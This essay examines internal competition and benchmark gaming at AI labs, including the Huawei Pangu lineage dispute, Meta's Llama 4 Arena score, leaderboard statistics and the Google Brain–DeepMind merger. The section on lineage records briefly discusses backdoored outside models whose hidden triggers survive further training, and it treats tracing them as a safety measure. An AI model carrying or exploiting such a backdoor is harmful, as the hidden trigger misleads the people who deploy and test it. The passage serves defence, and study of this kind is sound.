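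This can happen even if both numbers are accurate, unlike the leaderboard score in the dispute over Meta's Llama 4, which was misleading. A manager can subtract the 68 only if somebody has recorded where the model came from. The amount of training can also be a warning. If "a few hundred billion" tokens means 300 billion, that is about 2% of what Huawei reported for Pangu Pro MoE. A ten-point gain from so little training should have prompted someone to check the starting weights, although the small amount alone was not suspicious, because continued training of an existing model needs much less data.

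A hidden head start also changes how hard people work. In the tournament model described earlier, let one team begin with an advantage h, measured in the same units as effort and luck. Both teams then settle on

e = (W₁ − W₂)·g(h),

where g(h) measures how often luck almost exactly cancels the advantage. With the earlier prize gap of 4 and σ = 1, a head start of 2 cuts each team's effort from 1.13 to 0.42. The team without the head start wins about 8% of the time instead of half. After subtracting the cost of its effort, it can expect only 0.23 more than the loser's prize, down from 1.36. An outside job worth 0.5 more than the loser's prize would not have tempted its members in a fair contest, but now it would.

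Researchers with the best outside offers can leave first, so a company may lose the people it most needs to train models from scratch. The anonymous author said that several of the team's strongest members became discouraged after the 135-billion-parameter episode and that colleagues left for ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and other companies. Long hours and months away from their families could also have led them to leave, so the departures don't confirm the allegation.

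### Lineage records and safety

A lineage record lists the model whose weights a new model started from, the data and training that followed, and the test results at each stage. It can help a company decide who deserves a bonus, and it also helps the company trace safety problems. If researchers discover that an outside model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and that further training doesn't reliably remove it, a company with good records can find every product descended from that model and withdraw or repair it. Without them, the company may not know that its products are affected, and its customers are even less likely to find out. Safety testers also need to know a model's origin, because they might otherwise rely on a description of the training data that leaves out most of what the model learned from.

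The author repeated colleagues' claims that the small-model team had trained on dirty data to remove Qwen's watermark. If so, the attempt to hide the model's origin could have introduced new faults. However, the account describes no harm to customers, and building on an open model is often legitimate when the developer follows the licence and discloses the source. The alleged safety shortcut was failing to keep a record that Huawei's own rules required. Managers would share the blame, because enforcing a rule on only one of two competing teams puts that team at a disadvantage.

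Testing a finished model can't fully replace records of its training. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that statistics computed from a model's weights can fail after someone changes its structure, so a test may miss a real relationship. Tests can also find false relationships. *SELF* (2025) shows that carefully chosen inputs can make the unrelated models Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B look closely related under HuRef, a fingerprinting method that uses a model's inputs as well as its weights. Training logs and copies of the model saved at regular intervals would be better evidence in a dispute like Huawei's, especially if a team outside the contest kept them.

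### Horse racing

When a company has teams build the same thing in parallel and picks a winner, Chinese technology workers call it a "horse race" (赛马). The anonymous author used the term for a contest between two tokeniser vocabularies, one from each team. Neither was clearly better, and managers chose the small-model team's vocabulary so that all the models would use the same one. The author presented this as another defeat, but a shared vocabulary has practical advantages, and adopting one meant dropping one team's version.

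Running parallel projects can reduce the risk of failure. If each of two independent attempts has a 40% chance of failure, both fail only 16% of the time. For the 718-billion-parameter model, Huawei wanted a strong model, which either approach might deliver, but it also wanted to know whether Ascend chips could train one from scratch. Continuing DeepSeek's training would have provided little evidence about that. By the author's account, the from-scratch project eventually succeeded, so Huawei would not have learned this if it had stopped the project when it was behind. Running competing teams makes more sense when managers state in advance what each team is supposed to find out, and judge the team on that as well as on its score.

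### After the dispute

The lab's director confirmed leaving Huawei on 28 March 2026, eight days after attending an event where the company announced it would open-source Pangu. Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* linked the departure to the 2025 dispute, but neither Digitimes nor Li reported that the dispute had caused it. The former director founded a company that builds AI agents and was valued at $100 million by June.

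On 31 July Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model that it trained on Ascend chips with about 34 trillion tokens, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). An executive had promised in June to make Pangu the best in the world, but the technical report included no comparison with other companies' models. In September Huawei published the code for pretraining and later training, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Outsiders can now study how Huawei trains such a model, although code alone can't establish which weights a particular model started from. openPangu-2.1-Pro was due on Huawei's cloud service on 15 November, according to 日照新闻网's *华为云即将于本月中旬上线openPangu-2.1-Pro旗舰模型* (2026).

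## Meta's Llama 4 and the contest for a public leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a score that put it second on the best-known public leaderboard. Critics asked whether the model people could download was the one that had earned the score. Meta had earned it with a version it had not released, and a week later the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

### FAIR and GenAI

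Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun set up Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) in December 2013 to do open research. Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former Meta employees for *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*. One remembered FAIR as a place where a researcher could pitch a project to a manager "and just do it". GenAI, a newer organisation led by Ahmad Al-Dahle, builds generative models for Meta's products.

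FAIR developed the first Llama, released in February 2023, and Llama 2, released that July. Its Llama researchers fought over compute with another Meta research team that was working on a rival model. Meta eventually abandoned the rival model, but The Information reported that many of the original Llama researchers had left over the dispute. The first Llama paper had 14 authors, and more than half of them had left Meta within six months of its publication. Two of the researchers who left co-founded the French company Mistral AI.

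In January 2024 Meta put FAIR and GenAI into a single group, and a GenAI team took over the work on Llama. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less compute than the teams working on generative AI. Meta said it doesn't comment on compute allocation.

### The pressure from DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it said matched ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Meta responded with four "war rooms". According to The Decoder, two studied how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, a third examined DeepSeek's training data, and the fourth considered how to restructure Meta's own models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next Llama (Fortune, 2025). A Meta spokesperson played down the talk of panic.

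A few days later, in a comment on Meta's quarterly results quoted by Willison (2025), Zuckerberg said Llama 3 had been meant to make open models competitive and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". The Information reported that the model repeatedly fell short of Meta's internal expectations and that the company kept postponing the launch. When someone asked Zuckerberg why Meta had released it on a Saturday, he answered, "That's when it was ready."

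### Second place and thirty-second place

The version at issue was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models answered better. The score put Maverick just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena.

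Researchers reading Meta's documentation then noticed that the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025). Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the first ranking, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

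The fall of thirty places makes the released model look worse than it was. Score differences on Arena were often small, and popular models from Anthropic ranked below older ones from Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of the 101 the institute tracked at the time, based on an index built from many benchmarks. Maverick was a respectable model, but it didn't meet Zuckerberg's announced goal of leading.

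A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* described one source, an anonymous writer who claimed to have resigned from Meta over the practice. Al-Dahle replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said users were seeing uneven quality because outside services had not yet set the models up properly. He wrote in the statement VentureBeat published that Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready", and he expected the services to need several days.

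In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can pick a different version for each benchmark without training any of them on the answers. LeCun isn't a neutral witness, since he had led FAIR rather than the team that built Llama 4 and was leaving Meta to start his own company after disagreements with its new management. But Meta's own launch post supports him on Arena, the one benchmark where outsiders could check.

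### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would penalise a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. Arena starts with the recorded votes and looks for the strengths that would make them most likely. It can therefore rank A against C even if no visitor has compared them, as long as visitors have compared each with B.

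Arena then converts the strengths into points, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of its score after n votes is roughly

σ = 347/√n,

if one ignores ties and the uncertainty in its opponents' scores. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. Near the middle of a crowded table, an error of 11 points can move a model several places.

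### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined how companies used Arena. It drew on records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they started the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclosed this interest, and most of their contest records came from public data.

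Companies could test unreleased models on Arena under false names and see the scores privately. The researchers collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. They found another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, which brought Meta's total to 43. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

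Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data from Arena and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka took part in more than 3.3%. A company that serves its own model sees the questions visitors ask, which is useful because some of them recur. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

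To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. The first copy's training mixture contained no Arena data, the second's contained 30% and the third's 70%. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of a small Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order. So the mixture with 70% Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena's kind of question but didn't improve general knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish that Meta or anyone else trained this way.

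The researchers also entered two identical copies of another Cohere model on Arena without telling the operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. They also entered two different candidates for the same release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### The best of 27

A company that enters many variants and publishes only the best score will usually overstate how good its model is. Suppose it tests N equally good variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The highest score will on average exceed the true one by c_N·σ, where

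c_N = N ∫ z·φ(z)·Φ(z)^(N−1) dz.

φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The integrand combines the chance that one variant has an error of z with the chance that the other N − 1 all have smaller errors. The integral is multiplied by N because any of the N variants could be the winner.

| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
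|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 variants, the excess is 2.0 standard errors, or 22 points if each variant gets 1,000 votes. A company whose model has a true score of 1200 would publish about 1222, and would usually outrank a rival whose model has a true score of 1210 but was entered only once. Most of the advantage comes from the first ten variants, and going from 27 to 50 adds about 3 points.

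A lucky gain of 22 points can't explain Maverick's fall. Cohere's two candidates were 38 points apart with nine models between them, or roughly 4 points per place. If the spacing was similar elsewhere in the table, 22 points would move a model about five places, and Maverick fell thirty. Most of the difference must have come from how Meta had tuned the experimental version.

The calculation changes when the variants really differ. Let their true scores on Arena have a standard deviation of τ. The winner's published score will then exceed the average variant's true score by

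c_N·√(τ² + σ²),

and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead will be real. With 27 variants, τ = 20 and σ = 11, the winner appears 46 points better than the average variant. About 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck. The published lead is twice as large as when the variants were identical, but the false part is only half as large.

Private testing can therefore help a company choose a good model. Customers benefit only if the company releases the winner, and Meta released a different model. Even the real part of the winner's lead shows only that it is better at winning votes. If a variant's appeal to Arena's visitors correlates at 0.3 with its usefulness in a customer's work, the chosen variant will be only about half a standard deviation more useful than the average one. A company that could measure usefulness perfectly would gain two standard deviations from the same 27 variants.

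The same arithmetic applies to an internal leaderboard. A team that submits 27 candidates for a slot in the next model has an advantage over an equally good team that submits one, because it gets more chances to be lucky. Unlike Arena's operators, a manager can require both teams to record every run, and can then retest the two finalists on questions that neither has seen.

### What Arena disputed and what it changed

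Arena answered the study point by point. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias disappears as new visitors vote. The table above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible. Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They attribute an increase of about 100 points to 10 variants in their summary of the simulation, but about 50 points to 20 variants in their fuller description. As Arena pointed out, both figures depend on assumptions about how much the variants differ.

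Arena said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped and that the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes only its best score.

Part of the dispute was over what counted as an open model. Arena said open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests and that the researchers had wrongly put their share at 8.8%. But the researchers counted open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, whose share they put at 8.9%. The two categories together come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

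Arena had a stronger case about the training experiment, since ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, and Arena has neither. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings had agreed almost perfectly with Arena's. That agreement may not hold once developers train for the test, another case of Goodhart's law, so nobody knows how well a model that scored 49.9% on ArenaHard would do with human voters. On favouritism, Arena said any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that it had published this policy in March 2024. The researchers suspected that only certain companies had understood this.

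New votes reduce the bias gradually. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and a lucky excess of 13 points, 2,000 new votes bring the excess down to about 8, provided the old votes still count. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) adopted a rule that resembles this example. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would mark its score "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted after the release. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the leaderboard.

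Arena had tightened its rules by April 2026. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) classifies any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary, however many variants the company tested. A company that wants its score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule directly addresses what Meta did. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither, so companies may still test several variants and withhold disappointing results.

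### Rules that would make tuning pointless

Arena's written confirmation relies on companies to tell the truth. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, looked for a rule that would leave them with no reason to tune for a benchmark in the first place. In their model, each developer i has a model of true quality θᵢ and chooses an amount of effort eᵢ to spend on raising its benchmark score. The developer's payoff is

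R(rank) − c(eᵢ),

the reward for its place minus the cost of the effort. They prove that under the usual rules this game generally has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of choices from which nobody would gain by changing their own.

A small example shows why. Two models have true qualities of 60 and 59, first place is worth 10, and each extra point on the benchmark costs 1. If neither developer tunes, the developer of the weaker model can buy slightly more than one point and take first place. The other developer then buys points to take it back, and they continue until another round would cost more than the prize is worth. One of them gives up and spends nothing, so the other cuts its spending to avoid wasting money, which gives the first a reason to start again. Luck in the scores prevented this cycle in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, but here the scores involve no luck, so even the smallest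 lead always wins.

The remedy is a procedure called tune-before-test, in which the benchmark's operator trains every submitted model on the same small set of relevant examples before scoring it. The first examples help a model most, so further tuning by the developer then adds very little to its score. If an extra point now costs 12 instead of 1, the weaker developer would have to spend more than 12 to win a prize of 10. It therefore doesn't try, the stronger developer has no need to tune in response, and the ranking follows true quality. On one real benchmark, after the operator had trained the models for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the order, about 128 times as many.

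An operator can do this only with models it can train, which excludes many commercial ones unless their owners cooperate. A company comparing its own teams' candidates can do it with all of them because it owns the weights. Its managers can also change what a team gains by winning, while the operator of a public leaderboard can't control what first place is worth to Meta or Google.

### Choosing which results to advertise

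Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. A few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

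Companies have a lot of room to select flattering benchmarks. If two equally good models are compared on 20 benchmarks and luck decides each result independently, there is a 99% chance that each model will win on at least five. Each company can then publish an accurate table showing its model beating the other on five benchmarks.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements work more as marketing than as measurement. Their counts are consistent with that, but some of the variety may also reflect differences between products, since a company selling a coding model and one selling a video model have good reason to report different tests. Many of the benchmarks come from the industry that competes on them, with people in industry making up 43.9% of benchmark authors and academics 39.0%. The study left out model cards, where companies usually report safety tests, so it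 doesn't show whether developers are equally selective about safety.

### Research and safety at Meta after Llama 4

LeCun told the Financial Times that after the episode Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and that he "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" (quoted in Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*). Meta paid roughly $14–15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. LeCun then reported to Wang. Meta's newest models belong to a different family, Muse, and Llama 4 is still the latest Llama on Meta's *Llama 4* page for developers.

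It's hard to say how much of this was due to the leaderboard. Zuckerberg had promised to lead, so a model that had honestly ranked 32nd would also have disappointed him. The dispute probably made things worse by giving him a reason to distrust the people who built the model as well as the model itself.

Former employees told Goldman that Meta had been shifting resources from FAIR's exploratory research to product work since the merger of January 2024, more than a year before the Llama 4 launch. Not all of them objected. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, thought companies that wanted fundamental research should give the money to universities. A former FAIR researcher expected exploration to return after a period of exploiting what was already known. LeCun said in April 2025 that a separate product group left FAIR free to concentrate on long-term work, and called the moment "a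 new beginning", but nine months later he was leaving. GenAI had won the contest for Llama and, according to the former employees, for compute, but FAIR did not regain its former position after GenAI's fall.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the contest affected safety work. In its launch post, Meta described filtering the training data and testing the models with a new automated tool that imitates a moderately skilled person trying over several turns to get a harmful answer. Meta said the tool left its human testers free to look for new kinds of attack. The post gave no results from these tests and didn't specify whether Meta had tested the experimental version of Maverick, the released version or both. Which version it tested matters because tuning a model to please users can also change which requests it refuses.

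The post did report, as a measure of political bias, that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Reducing refusals was a decision about how the product should behave, and it isn't evidence that Meta omitted a test. LeCun also didn't accuse the team of neglecting safety.

The multitask model gives a reason to suspect that work on dozens of variants for Arena took time away from less visible work, including safety. Checking this would require Meta's records of who worked on what in early 2025 and the dates it finished safety tests on the version released for download.

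## Google's merger of two rival laboratories

Meta moved its Llama work from one research group to another. Google made a larger change in April 2023, when it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had each been building their own large models. If rivalry between them had been driving Google's progress, that progress should have slowed after the merger. This is a rough test, because much else changed at the same time.

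### Brain and DeepMind before 2023

Jeff Dean and colleagues started Brain inside Google in 2011. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. DeepMind continued to run its research largely independently, according to Cronica IA's *A Story of Fall and Rise*. A former high-ranking engineer quoted in the newsletter 94040's *Google* said Dean "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army, highly efficient under a single general".

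The laboratories shared some tools but duplicated others. Both adopted JAX, a Google framework for training models, but Brain wrote a library called Flax on top of it, while DeepMind wrote its own, Haiku. They also trained separate language models. Brain researchers worked on LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind built Gopher, Chinchilla and the chatbot Sparrow.

Two papers from spring 2022 show what the duplication could cost. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. Training takes roughly

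C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They found that D should be about 20 times N, far more data per parameter than developers were using. A week later Chowdhery and colleagues at Google published *PaLM*, about a model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have been better spent on a model of about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens, which would also have cost roughly a quarter as much to run.

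The rivalry may not be to blame for this, since PaLM's training may have been too far along to change and DeepMind had made the same mistake with Gopher. But Google paid for both projects, and DeepMind's finding applied directly to Google Brain's most expensive model.

The two laboratories were also very inventive while they were rivals. ETCentric's *Google Restructures AI Research Units into Google DeepMind* (2023) lists among their work the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, the speech generator WaveNet and the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Hassabis told Fortune that about 90% of the modern AI industry rests on the two groups' work (Lichtenberg, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, 2026).

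However, few of these inventions came from a race between Brain and DeepMind. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold's accuracy in CASP, a contest in which laboratories around the world predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet published. Google researchers working on translation developed the Transformer, which DeepMind then used in its own language models. Long-term funding and freedom to choose problems explain this record at least as well as internal rivalry does.

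### The "code red" and the merger

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Fortune, 2026). Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, the following February, with an advertisement that contained a wrong answer. Sissie Hsiao, the vice-president in charge of the chatbot, said the company had asked for "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz.

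On 20 April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Brain and DeepMind into one unit under Hassabis. Hassabis told staff in a note that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how they made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) quotes in its headline the company's aim to "significantly accelerate" progress. Dean became chief scientist, and his first major project was a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text.

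Both leaders have since attributed the merger mainly to a shortage of compute. Hassabis told Shontell that even Google didn't have enough for two frontier projects. Dean came to think it was "silly to fragment our efforts and our compute", according to thetranscriptdesk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. The joint model's name, Gemini, refers to the twins.

Their argument holds for some projects and not for others. Suppose two laboratories each get half the chips, and the company keeps the better of their two models. If their scores vary by luck and judgment with a standard deviation of σ, the better one will on average beat the typical one by 0.56σ, the same figure as for two variants on Arena. If one laboratory gets all the chips instead, its score rises by g, the gain from doubling compute. Pooling is better when

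g > 0.56σ.

For a large training run with a well-understood method, σ might be 4 points and g 5, so pooling would gain 5 points and a contest 2.2. For an untested idea, σ might be 10 and g only 1, so a contest would gain 5.6 points and pooling 1. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports that the original Transformer was trained on eight graphics chips in three and a half days. PaLM took more than 6,000 of Google's chips. By 2023 Google's most urgent project was a large training run like PaLM's, and the company no longer had room in its data centres for two of them. It could still have let small teams compete over new ideas, as OpenAI's managers can with their flexible pools of compute.

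### Google's results after the merger

The first Gemini models came out in December 2023, eight months after the merger, and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed in February 2024. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that investors no longer thought Google was behind. According to FutureSearch, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, 3.1 Pro, both went straight to first place on an index of model intelligence. OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 with a code red of its own.

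Google then fell behind again. Gemini 3.5 Pro was repeatedly late, and a DeepMind employee told Axios that the company had neglected coding agents while it defended search from ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). In August 2026 Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman, and Dean left to start a new laboratory (The Verge, *Does Google even want to win at AI?*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, said DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and blamed departures and poor compute allocation.

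That verdict held for less than two months. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced a model that matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It scored 53, up from 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In late October another model in the series, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place.

Google therefore went from behind to first, fell behind again and then regained first place, all with a single laboratory. The merger may have been necessary for any of this, but it can't explain the swings. The August reorganisation can't have contributed much to Argon either, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, had confirmed in July that a very large pretraining run for Gemini 4 was already under way.

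A clean comparison with the years before 2023 isn't possible. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $52.5 billion in 2024, so the merged laboratory worked with far more hardware than its predecessors had. Other companies also sped up, without a merger. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. ChatGPT also changed what Google wanted from its researchers, so counting famous inventions before 2023 and product releases afterwards would mostly measure that change.

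The merger didn't end internal competition. CTech reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that some London-based leaders lost influence over Gemini after Kavukcuoglu moved to Google's headquarters in California. Four sources said bureaucracy had slowed releases. Google declined to comment on those claims. DeepMind must also share Google's chips with consumer products and the cloud business, which sells computing power to outside customers. An engineer told Fortune that Google's usual response to a failing project was "a huge reorg" and a reallocation of compute.

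### Google DeepMind's capability index

Google has a measure of its own that might show whether it is speeding up. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, which helps when older tests become too easy to separate good models. Epoch AI, which publishes such an index, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Further steps of one unit bring it to 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains on that benchmark shrink, but the index continues to rise by one unit each time. Its steadiness depends partly on this assumed curve, so a straight line on an index is weaker evidence than a straight line on a thermometer.

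In October 2026 Google published the results of its internal index in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that the index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Because Google increased both, the score can't show how much reorganising contributed.

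It may seem odd that AI could write most of the code without making research much faster. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for processors, gives the reason. If a share p of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI makes it five times as fast, the project speeds up by 32%. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments and coding takes only 10%, the gain is 9%. A laboratory that is short of chips will therefore get less from AI-written code than one with chips to spare.

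The following month Kavukcuoglu sounded more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) counts four Gemini 4 releases between 13 October and 18 November, and adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

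These statements can both be true. Releasing four models from one family in five weeks is a faster schedule, but it needn't mean that capability is growing faster. A real change would also take time to show up in an index. If the index normally rises 12 points a year and research becomes 32% faster, the extra rise after three months is about one point. That would be too small to notice if individual models usually score three points above or below the trend.

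Google also had reasons to be careful in October and optimistic in November. The October finding appeared in a safety report, where evidence that AI was accelerating AI research would have raised the assessed risk. Investors, however, want to hear about acceleration. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called recursive self-improvement "a core component of the entire investment logic", according to Longport's *Google DeepMind executive*. Neither account shows any sign of dishonesty, but the October one gave figures that people can compare with later ones.

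OpenAI and Anthropic measure AI's contribution to the work rather than the resulting models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

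OpenAI's breakdown is the most useful for everyday management because managers can use it to decide which work to delegate and which tools to fix. But it covers only tasks researchers chose to delegate, so the rate can rise because researchers have learned not to delegate hopeless tasks. Anthropic's figure can help show where people need to supervise more closely. It would be a poor target, since a team could raise it by letting Claude lead work that a person should have led, much as Meta's staff raised their token counts. DeepMind's index is harder for one team to inflate. It can help executives judge whether the whole programme is getting faster, but it doesn't show which team deserves more compute.

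Fewer people may soon be involved in that choice. AI agents already control part of the compute Google uses to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). An agent that assigns chips according to a score can take them away from work the score doesn't measure faster than a committee would, unless someone reserves compute for that work in advance.

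### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late system card

Hassabis also told Shontell that the merged company was recovering the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier, which meant moving fast and taking "calculated risks" while staying rigorous about what it shipped. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how these aims could conflict.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would come when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety, including by having people try to make it misbehave (Zeff, 2025, *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*). But within a week Google had opened the model to free users of its Gemini app. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after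 the release, and outside experts complained that it gave too little detail to judge the model's risks.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had agreed to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly and to explain what part outsiders, such as government institutes, had played in testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute (Booth, 2025, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*).

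The parliamentarians complained about disclosure, but Google's reply addressed whether it had tested the model. Nothing public shows that it skipped a test. If Google delayed the model card to release the model sooner, it took a safety shortcut, because people outside the company couldn't examine the evidence while the public was already using the model. Calling the release experimental doesn't remove this problem, and shows only that Google had tied the card to a product label rather than to the number of people who could use the model.

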